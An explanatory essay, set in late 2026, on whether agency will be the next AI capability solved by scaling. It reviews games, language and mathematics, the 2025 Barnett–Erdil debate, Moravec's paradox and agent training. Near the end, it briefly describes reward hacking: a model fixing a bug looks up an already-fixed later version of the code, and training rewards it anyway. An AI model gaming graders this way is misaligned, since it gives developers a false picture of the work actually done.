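# Whether agency is the next AI capability that scaling solves, ahead of multimodality, long context and robotics

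## What it means for scaling to solve a domain, and how games, language and mathematics were solved

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) model means improving it by adding parameters, data or computation, either during training or at the time of use, without a new basic method. Machines went from weak to expert at games, language and then mathematics while researchers scaled up their systems, and in 2025 forecasters argued about which capability would come next. Some expected agency, the ability to carry out a task of many dependent steps with little human help, including noticing and repairing mistakes. The other candidates were multimodality, the ability to take in or produce images, video and sound as well as text; long context, the ability to use a very large amount of input at once; and robotics, in which a model turns camera images and instructions into a machine's movements.

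By December 2026 there is a lot of evidence to compare with those forecasts. Some of it appears in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a system that could do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.) Models now work as agents, which means that software runs the model in a loop where it acts through tools, receives the result and acts again. Agents complete some software tasks that take a human expert more than 16 hours. They do worse on messy work without clear success criteria, weak perception limits them, and robotics lags behind.

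Two kinds of training produced most of these abilities. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then attempts tasks, an automatic check tests each result, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

### Three thresholds

People who call a domain "solved" may have any of these in mind:

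1. Models saturate the benchmark. The best of them score so near the maximum on a standard test that the test no longer tells them apart.
2. Models reach expert level. They match or beat skilled specialists at the work that the test was meant to sample.
3. Models become reliable and cheap enough for unsupervised use. Someone can hand the work over without checking it, at a price worth paying.

Software tasks show how far apart the first and the third can be. METR, which tests the most advanced models, records how long human experts take to complete a set of tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. 80,000 Hours reports that in September 2026 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts over 16 hours, beyond the range of METR's original scale. By that measure, models had saturated the benchmark. For an 80% success rate, the task length dropped to two or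 three hours. Even at that rate, one task in five fails, and the person who assigned the work doesn't know which one.

Part of the gap arises because errors compound over many steps. If a task such as finding and booking a hotel takes 20 steps, and one failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such tasks. At 99% per step it finishes about 82%, and finishing 99% of them would require about 99.95% per step. These figures hold only if errors are independent and never corrected, so a model that catches its own mistakes will do better. Still, they show why a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap in usefulness, and why getting from most tasks to nearly all of them takes much more improvement.

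A high price can also keep a model that has passed one threshold from passing the next. 80,000 Hours estimates that a customer could get capabilities two years early by paying 100,000 times more for computation at the time of use. A model that reaches expert level only at that price has passed the second threshold but, for nearly all purposes, not the third.

### Games

Computers mastered chess first, but slowly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that they took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman level. The programs behind this progress, including Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, learned fairly little. Experts wrote down the features of a good position, such as material, mobility and king safety. Programmers gave each feature a weight, and a fast search examined enormous numbers of continuations.

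That recipe did not work well for Go. According to the book *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, and programs had to learn from data. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968, beginner level to some time before 1987 and superhuman level to 2017. Programs therefore took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

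According to Scientific American, DeepMind's AlphaGo trained by analysing millions of moves by human experts and then playing many games against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that its successor used no human games, starting from random play and practising only against itself. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee, and after 40 days it had surpassed the version that beat Ke.

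Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied a more general program, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its only knowledge at the start was the rules. A neural network takes in a position and gives out two things: a probability for each possible move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of how the game will end. A search uses both to explore continuations, and arrives at its own, usually better, move probabilities **π**. The program plays a whole game this way against itself, and the rules then supply the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training changes the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

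l = (z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which makes the next round of games more useful for training. Each game is scored only by its final position, so nobody has to label the data.

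In this scheme, more compute allows more practice. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate games and 64 newer ones to train AlphaZero on them. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, in under 2. In Go it took 8 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, whereas DeepMind had trained the strongest earlier versions for about 100 times as long. The fully trained program played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied more on learned judgement and less on brute-force search.

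These amounts of compute were extraordinary for their time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) finds that the compute used to train record-setting models doubled about every 20 months up to 2009 and every seven to nine months afterwards. It excludes two versions of AlphaGo from one of its trends as outliers. Still, Silver and Hassabis credited AlphaGo Zero's strength mostly to the change of algorithm. Another decade of faster hardware running hand-written rules might not have achieved the same result in Go.

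### Language

Language models learn from internet text, which supplies both the prediction problems and their answers. During pretraining, the model predicts a missing piece of a passage, usually the next word. The training procedure compares the prediction with what the writer wrote and adjusts the model's parameters to make a better prediction more likely next time. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data.

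Language is also the purest case of scaling of the three. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4, released in 2023, beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. It also solved the Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which researchers in the 2010s had treated as a test of real understanding. According to 80,000 Hours, the biggest cause of the improvement was applying far more compute to the same techniques. Training compute for leading models grew more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms also made each unit of compute go about three times further each year, so "effective" compute grew about twelvefold a year. The chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times.

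By 2020, researchers had published scaling laws, which are regular relationships between compute and performance, so people who followed that work could anticipate GPT-4 when others could not. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer questions about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered them easily.

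How long language models took to go from weak to expert depends on what counts as the domain. Fluent prose and broad school knowledge took about four years. Expert reasoning in words took longer. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others mostly cannot. On style, a New York Times test in March 2026 found that a majority of people preferred AI writing to passages by famous literary authors, including Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. That is a strong result at the second threshold, though readers' preferences don't show whether the text is true.

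Next-word prediction is easy to check, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model's output is useful. A model can predict internet text very well and still produce useless output, since much of the text on the internet is useless. OpenAI therefore added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training favours the kind they rate as helpful. Collecting these ratings takes far more work than checking a predicted word, but this didn't stop progress, probably because models had already gained most of their ability in pretraining.

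### Mathematics

Pretraining alone left language models poor at mathematics, and before reasoning models they could hardly multiply two numbers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed this. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and gives an answer; if the answer is right, training makes reasoning of that kind more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, the method had failed before 2023 because each step was too unreliable. The chain soon went wrong, and a model that never reaches a right answer gives training nothing to reinforce. Scaled-up pretraining made the steps reliable enough for models to reach some right answers, which training could then reinforce.

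OpenAI's o1, in the autumn of 2024, was the first prominent model of this type. It started from GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, and reached 70% on GPQA Diamond, about the level of people with doctorates. o3 followed three months later and solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, of which o1 had solved almost none. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with a simple version of the method, using only about $1 million of compute.

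That small sum left much room to grow. Reinforcement learning took up a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and takes up the majority in 2026. The method also produces its own training data, since a laboratory can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the solutions that pass the check and train the next model on them. Models also came to use more compute when working on a problem. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour, while the system that solved the first of the great problems of 2026 worked for the equivalent of something like a thousand years.

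Results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, show how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. The contest requires full proofs, so a lucky final answer earns little. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, enough for gold, and that a model from the Chinese company RedNote scored all 42 in July 2026. The RedNote model was the lightest in its family. Huawei's system also got full marks, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, little more than a year after that tier was released. Even 80,000 Hours, which expected fast progress, was years too slow when it forecast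 in August 2025 that the top FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

Research mathematics soon followed. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by late May 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of them, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the rest. An expert might have made any one of these improvements in a few months.

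A much more significant result came in September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize version is about what can happen when the outside force on the fluid is smooth, and the model's proof shows that the equations can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports a dispute over where the proof came from and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations.

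The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, was solved in stages over about three months. It dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie, which governs how the prime numbers are spread. During the summer, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude failed to prove it but raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October, an AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts managed to understand the proof (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he found working with Claude. Written out, it ran to more than 250,000 pages (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026).

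No referee could read that, but Alpöge had supplied the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified the proof in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in it matched that statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, though mathematicians will take much longer to understand it.

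About two years passed between o1 and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics has also passed the third threshold, though in an unusual way, because a model that fails at nine proofs out of ten can still be trustworthy if a machine rejects the nine. The check used in training can also filter the model's answers in use, so reliability requires only more attempts. This holds where someone has stated the problem formally. Many problems remain unsolved. By September 2026, AI had solved six of the 50 research problems in another Epoch AI collection of unsolved problems.

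### The conditions they shared

Although the methods differed, games, language and mathematics had some circumstances in common, and we can ask whether any other domain shares them.

1. Is there abundant data, or unlimited practice? Go offered endless games against oneself, and language the text of the internet. Mathematics offered large stocks of problems, to which the models added their own verified solutions.
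2. Is there a cheap check of success? The rules of Go decide who has won. The next word is already on the page, and a program can compare an answer or verify a formal proof. Wherever people have to judge, each judgement costs time and money.
3. Can fast-growing compute go into it? Compute must be increasing, and the first two conditions must let the domain absorb it. Ten times the chips help little if the supply of practice, or of judgements, stays the same.

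The second condition probably best distinguishes domains, and forecasters noticed it early, though for the wrong reason. In a well-known 2013 economics paper, quoted by Erdil (2025) in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Frey and Osborne argued that computers would do well where people could specify a problem and measure success, because a programmer would have to write the procedure. Deep learning removed that need, but Erdil argues that clear measures of success still matter because they make it easier to improve a model through reinforcement learning.

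These conditions are not sufficient for scaling to solve a domain. In Go and mathematics, researchers first found a new method (self-play with a learned network in Go, reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning in mathematics), and scaling it up then solved the domain. Mathematics also needed a model that could sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning could begin. Only the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 comes close to scaling in the strict sense. Someone who predicts that scaling will solve a domain is therefore often predicting, perhaps without noticing, that researchers will find a method that makes additional compute effective there.

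There is also a selection effect, since games, language and mathematics are on the list because they were solved. They therefore cannot show how often a domain with the same advantages remains unsolved. For almost twenty years after Deep Blue, Go would have been the standard example of such a domain. Even among the solved domains, the time taken to cross the human range varies widely. AI Impacts (2020) gives more than 30 years for draughts, about twenty for the computer game StarCraft, and three for going from untrained to trained human level at classifying images.

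Scaling has not solved every game. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a report on a July 2026 test by Ben Ou and Greg Burnham, in which frontier models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times. The models did not improve with practice and scored far below expert humans. AlphaZero improved over a vast number of games because training changed its parameters after each batch, whereas these models had to learn during play from a small number of games. A domain can therefore offer plenty of practice in principle even when a system has no good way to learn from it.

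In a May 2026 newsletter, Burnham argued that a new reasoning benchmark can no longer combine all four of these features: it uses only text, its tasks are short, its answers are easy to grade, and human experts outperform models on it.

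## The 2025 argument over which capability would come next

A benchmark that drops one of those four features usually tests an ability that forecasters were already arguing about in the spring of 2025. If it adds images, it tests multimodality, and if its tasks are long, it tests agency or long context. The fullest version of the forecasters' argument is a conversation on Epoch AI's podcast between Matthew Barnett, whose timelines were among the shortest at the institute, and Ege Erdil, whose timelines were among the longest. Barnett expected AI to lift economic growth above 5% a year within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected this to take about 35. Both therefore had in mind the third threshold, at which AI is reliable and cheap enough to take over ordinary work.

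### How many domains were left

Barnett argued that AI had solved game playing in the late 2010s and natural language in the early 2020s, and was now solving mathematics and reasoning. If a fixed number of domains separated AI from everything people can do, and three or four remained, AI would solve them in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. He then suggested that only two or three might remain, because agency might be solved as quickly as language had been, leaving perhaps only multimodality or robotics. He asked how Erdil could be confident that these domains would still be unsolved when the current build-up of computing power ended.

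Erdil replied that the build-up was smaller than it looked. Training compute rose by about nine orders of magnitude during the earlier advances, and he expected it to rise by little more than three further orders by 2030. He thought that might be enough for one more advance on the scale of mathematics, after which growth in compute would slow and later advances would take longer. He guessed that the next advance would not be agency. It might be long context or genuine multimodality, though he found it hard to say which.

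Erdil also distrusted short lists of what remained to be solved. In 2010, he said, someone could equally have believed that only one or two problems were left. Models had since learned to answer LeCun's questions about what happens to objects when someone moves them, but the economy had changed little because other weaknesses that nobody had paid attention to became the bottleneck. Barnett answered that the capabilities might have little economic effect separately and a large one together, so the small effects so far would be weak evidence of how much remained to be solved, and Erdil accepted this.

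Barnett and Erdil hardly differed on the state of agents in early 2025. Barnett had tried Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, and found that it got stuck in loops, rereading the same content or failing to work out which button led to the next page. Erdil cited Anthropic's Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude's pretraining data included so many guides to the game that it could have advised a stuck human player, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. When something unexpected happened, models often treated it as a fault in the game rather than their own mistake.

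Erdil pointed out that models also failed at puzzles of only a few steps, so poor memory over a long session might not fully explain such failures. The puzzles came from Colin Fraser, who writes about the limits of language models. In one, a directory holds numbered files, one of which contains a password, and every command costs the model a dollar. The instructions add that if a file is empty, all files with smaller numbers are empty too. The password must then be in the last file, because if it were anywhere else, the last file would be empty, and by the rule so would the file with the password. Reasoning models opened files at random until they found it. In another puzzle, a password worth $3 is placed at random in one of ten files, and each look costs $1. Finding it takes five or six looks on average, so the sensible choice is not to play. The models usually played and lost money. Barnett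 expected models to master this class of puzzle within a few years, and Erdil thought it would take longer.

Barnett thought a different weakness mattered most. He said that after a few hours of conversation a model lost track of even the broad outline, whereas most jobs depend on background that a worker builds up over time. He thought this might change within a few years, and that the change would create a great deal of value even without multimodality. He and Erdil differed partly in how they classified the same advance. A model that could keep track of a week of work would have been the advance Barnett was waiting for, and Erdil could have counted it as progress in long context.

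### The missing record of plans and their execution

Erdil thought that agents lacked data above all. He imagined someone from the future handing over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) recording models as they made plans and carried them out, and put the chance above 80% that this data could supply what existing models were missing. But nobody had such records or knew how much they would cost to generate. The internet is full of finished work and how-to advice, but it contains far fewer step-by-step accounts of someone doing the work, making a mistake and recovering.

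Barnett suggested training models on recordings of people at their jobs. The recordings could be incomplete, as long as they made a model good enough to succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning could then improve it, as it had in mathematics. Erdil agreed that this was probably the most promising route.

They still disagreed about transfer, meaning how far training on some tasks improves a model at others. Barnett had not expected language models to handle unfamiliar conversations as well as they did, so he was open to the idea that agency would spread similarly from a limited set of tasks. Erdil thought that reasoning models mostly pieced together facts from pretraining. He had never seen one propose a mathematical definition that a mathematician found interesting, despite how much the models knew. He also noted that OpenAI's o3 was the best at competitive programming while Anthropic's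 Sonnet models were better at ordinary software engineering, even though the two skills go together in people.

The point about mathematics is weaker now, because within two years models were proving famous conjectures, although proving a conjecture is different from devising a fruitful new definition. By his own account, Erdil had already forecast progress in mathematics poorly. In a debate in November 2023, he expected models to take about twice as long as they did to approach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He could still be right about agency, because he had a reason for treating it differently from mathematics.

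### Moravec's paradox

That reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes this statement in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. He argued that the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have a billion years of experience built into them, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People do it badly, so they mistake it for something intrinsically difficult.

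Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, revised this explanation to focus on learning algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The genome holds about 400 megabytes by his estimate, so people cannot inherit skills as preset connection strengths. Natural selection can only have improved the brain's layout, its basic instincts and the way it learns. Leading AI models already use at least as much compute as a brain, and far more data, so wherever people still do better, their algorithms must be better. Those algorithms should be best for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. General reasoning is too recent. Communication is old, but being good at it brought little advantage among animals that were bad at it.

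Nobody can measure how strongly selection worked on a skill in the distant past, so Erdil proposed using how much people differ at it as a proxy. On the podcast, he gave the example of chess, where computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold improvement in hardware and software combined to get from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. Human brains differ far too little in size or energy use to account for such a gap, which suggests that selection never refined the ability to play chess. The amount of food people need, by contrast, varies by far less than a factor of 100,000. A narrow spread therefore suggests that selection heavily refined a skill and that it will be hard for machines to match.

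In December 2024, Erdil used this to predict the order in which work would be automated. The abstract parts of mathematics and research would come early, along with software engineering, novels, music, digital art and large parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later because it needs dexterity. The forecast has held up well for mathematics and software.

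The list did not include agency as such, but on the podcast Erdil grouped it with the hard skills because nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and adapt it when circumstances change. Job interviews hardly test for something so common, and by his proxy that makes it more like walking than chess. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) roughly estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than 10 times faster at agentic work such as compiling a research report. He expected agentic, multimodal and long-context tasks to make AI even slower and more expensive.

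The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu that spring, used the same argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that no animal can book a flight, and that making a long-term plan and sticking to it in an unfamiliar setting is what sets people apart from other animals. The ability must therefore have evolved recently, so on Moravec's reasoning AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil answered that animals do pursue long-term goals and already have most of the abilities that a good worker needs. He thought people pulled ahead because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from.

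Both have a point, because agency has old and new parts. Noticing that something has gone wrong and trying another way is old, since a lion does it when a gazelle changes direction. Running a project for a year is new, and people differ enormously at it. Erdil's own list placed senior management among the early candidates for this reason. The same proxy puts agency early or late depending on which part someone has in mind, so it is a weak guide to whether agency comes next.

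Narayanan rejects the paradox. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and that researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they are bound to show an inverse relationship. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that evolution had made hard to reproduce, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. Narayanan suggests that AI reasoning may be limited in fields like law because nobody can give a model quick and accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. This explanation accounts for AI's success at Go and mathematics at least as well as evolution does. It also implies, more specifically, that agents should improve first at tasks where a program can check their work.

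### What the pace of past advances implies

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu used the count of domains to estimate that big advances had come roughly once every three years, or once for every three orders of magnitude of training compute. He saw room for perhaps three or four more orders before data centres, chip factories and power supply would take up a sizeable share of world output. At that rate, the remaining growth would allow one more advance. He named three capabilities that might be missing: coherence over very long tasks, agency, and a full multimodal understanding like a human's.

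The two versions of the rate agree only while compute grows as fast as before. As an illustration, take three orders of magnitude as the price of an advance:

- At nine orders per decade, compute grows by 0.9 orders a year, or nearly eightfold. The advance takes 3 / 0.9 ≈ 3.3 years.
- At 4.5-fold growth a year, compute grows by log₁₀ 4.5 ≈ 0.65 orders a year. The advance takes 3 / 0.65 ≈ 4.6 years.

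At the slower rate, two or three advances would take roughly 9 to 14 years, close to Barnett's estimate. But those advances would need six to nine orders of magnitude, and Besiroglu's three or four would run out after five or six years.

The slower rate is also closer to what happened. Besiroglu counted his nine or ten orders of magnitude from AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, so they took about twelve and a half years. Nine orders over that period is about fivefold growth a year, and at that rate three orders take a little over four years. If better algorithms count as extra compute and effective compute grows twelvefold a year, three orders take under three years. But each past advance must then have required more than three effective orders too, so counting algorithms shortens the estimate by less than that figure suggests.

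Three events are very few to base a rate on. If big advances came at random with a constant average frequency, three in ten years would be compatible, at the 95% level, with anything from one every 14 months to one every 16 years. The count is also a matter of choice, and would be higher if it included image recognition or treated coding and mathematics separately.

Patel also asked why agency should need three orders of magnitude more compute when turning a pretrained model into a chatbot or a reasoning model had taken something like 1% more. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of tokens of text and many smaller inventions, and agency might look just as simple after years of similar work. Erdil added that AlphaZero had also seemed like a general recipe until people tried it on mathematics and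 got poor results. He expected researchers to discover a new method for agency and then scale it up, and did not think that training "GPT 6 or 7 or 8" would be enough. On that view, researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to a method, and the amount needed for an advance can vary enormously.

In March 2025, Erdil had tried a different kind of estimate for abilities at which models were still too weak to show a trend. The human brain is evidence that about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training can be enough, given the right learning algorithm. AI developers already had that much compute, so they must have lacked the algorithm. Evolution cannot have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and AI research had used at most about 10³⁰. Erdil spread the chance of success evenly over the fifteen orders of magnitude in between. A thousandfold rise by 2030 would cover three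 of them, giving a 20% chance, which he halved to 10% to allow for errors in the model. On the podcast he said perhaps 15%. Both figures are for AI on a par with the human brain, and the even spread mainly reflects ignorance about how much compute the search will take. The estimate still explains how someone whose median forecast was decades away could take success by 2030 seriously.

### The chance that agency comes first

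A count or a rate helps to estimate when the next advance will arrive, but not which it will be. For that, suppose as an illustration that researchers solve four domains independently, each at its own constant rate λ per year. The chance that agency comes first is then its share of the total:

P(agency first) = λ(agency) / [λ(agency) + λ(long context) + λ(multimodality) + λ(robotics)]

This holds because, in any short interval before the first capability is solved, each capability's chance of being solved is proportional to its rate. If all four rates are equal, agency has a 25% chance of coming first. If agency's rate is three times each of the others, its chance is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 50%.

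Agency can therefore be the most likely capability to come next and still have less than an even chance. If its rate is twice that of each of its three rivals, it has a 40% chance of coming first and each rival has 20%. Erdil did not have to be especially pessimistic about agents to guess that agency would probably not come next. Anyone who gave the three other candidates a fair chance should have guessed the same.

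Agency could still be solved soon even if another capability is solved first. Suppose Besiroglu's one advance every three years is the combined rate for all four domains. If the four rates are equal, agency takes 12 years on average and has a 34% chance of being solved within five. If agency's rate is three times that of each other domain, the average is six years and the chance is 57%.

If a slowdown in compute delays all four domains by the same factor, their order doesn't change. Erdil's argument about nine orders of magnitude therefore concerned timing. His doubts about agency in particular rested on Moravec's paradox, the missing data and the lack of a clear upward trend.

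The formula's weak point is its assumption that the capabilities arrive independently. An agent that books a hotel has to read the screen, remember which dates it has already tried and carry out the plan. If agency in general requires perception, memory and execution, it arrives only when the last of the three does, so it cannot come before multimodality or long context. It also takes longer on average than any one of them. If each takes ten years on average, and they progress independently, the average wait for all three is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 18 years.

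Other links between the domains speed up progress. Better pretraining improves several of them at once, and practice on computer tasks can teach a model both to read screens and to recover from errors. Domains that improve for the same reasons tend to be solved at about the same time, and then their order may depend on little more than how strictly someone sets each threshold. In software, most of the work is text, so a model can become a strong agent while it still misreads images. Agency in software can therefore come before multimodality, even if agency across all kinds of work cannot.

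### What the debaters did next

In April 2025 Fortune reported that Erdil and Barnett would join Besiroglu's new company, Mechanize, which aims to automate work throughout the economy. Patel is one of its investors. The next month, *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) set out a shared position close to Barnett's suggestion on the podcast. Developers should first train models on data from professionals at work, so that the models succeed at least sometimes, and then apply reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces. Models trained this way had so far become good at narrow tasks without generalising well, which the three considered "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They expected richer and more varied practice to produce more general agency.

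They did not expect this to be quick. A program can check whether new code passes a set of tests, but it can't easily judge whether the code will be maintainable, or whether an agent has understood a customer who has no exact specification in mind. Software engineering might therefore be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" white-collar jobs that AI automates, with coding automated early and the rest of the job near the end. This distinction also reconciles Erdil's early date for software engineering with his late one for agency. In April 2025 he had put his median estimate for automating all remote work at about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

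By May 2026 Mechanize was building practice environments for software work and selling them to leading AI laboratories. Judging by their titles, none of the six essays featured on its website was a new forecast of dates. The company profits if weak agency is due to a shortage of good environments, so its diagnosis warrants some caution, although Erdil had already attributed weak agency to missing data while he was at Epoch.

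Erdil had also said he would change his mind if he saw a clear and rapid trend on an agency benchmark he could trust, or if models became competent at games for which they had no walkthrough. Besiroglu wanted to see a model finish a newly released video game it had never encountered. For much of 2025, events supported their view. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and coding, but these gains did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company concluded that models basically could not make rapid progress by transferring skills from easily checked tasks to other work.

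Then software agents improved sharply. In February, Simon Willison (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that coding agents basically began to work in December 2025, with much better coherence over long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, whose views had been close to Barnett's in the 2023 debate with Erdil, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. Within weeks, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called the ones about software engineering much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt went further in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided that the result is easy to check and the task needs few new ideas. For 90% success, his forecast dropped to tasks that take people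 hours or days.

This is the kind of trend Erdil had been missing, but it covers only agentic tasks whose results programs can check. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, still listed complex real-world tasks among the main gaps. That same month, frontier models played the board game Earthborne Rangers badly, and it is close to the unfamiliar game that Erdil and Besiroglu had asked for.

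## How language models are trained to act over many steps

Fixing a bug is a typical agentic task whose result a program can check. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong total whenever an order includes a discount code, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The software that runs the model in its loop is the harness. A session might go like this:

1. The model reads the request and writes a command that searches the shop's code for the word "discount".
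2. The harness runs the command and adds the output, a list of files, to the model's input.
3. The model opens the likeliest file, changes a line and runs the shop's tests.
4. Two tests fail. From the error messages, the model works out that its change broke refunds, so it undoes the change and tries another.
5. All the tests pass, and the model submits the new code.

Between steps, the model retains only what the harness puts back into its input, so each call includes the record of the session so far. This makes agents expensive to run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that agentic coding tasks use about 3,500 times as many tokens as typical single-round reasoning tasks, and that input tokens account for most of the cost.

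### Practice and reinforcement

AI laboratories make up for the shortage of recorded work by training models in practice environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe the environment as everything the agent can act on, such as a copy of the code and an operating system to run it in. A task adds a written request and a grader, usually a program that scores the result. For a bug fix, the grader runs tests that the broken code fails.

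The training procedure runs the model on the same task many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. In one common method, the grader gives each attempt *i* a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and the procedure compares it with the group's average r̄:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

If 4 of 64 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.0625, so each success scores about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely.

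When all attempts at a task fail, or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already completes at least 2–3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a trainer might replace the task with a harder one.

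The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up a later version of the code in which someone had already fixed it. Training reinforces this just as strongly as a real fix, so developers often revise a grader many times before they trust it.

### One result for thousands of actions

A successful attempt at the discount bug may include twenty useless searches and one edit that mattered, but the reward comes only at the end and covers all of them equally. Working out which actions deserve the reward is called credit assignment. Over many attempts, the useful actions stand out because they occur more often in successes, but this takes a lot of attempts when each one is long. AlphaZero also got a single result per game, but its search gave it a better set of move probabilities to learn from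 at every position, which an agent trained only on the final result doesn't have.

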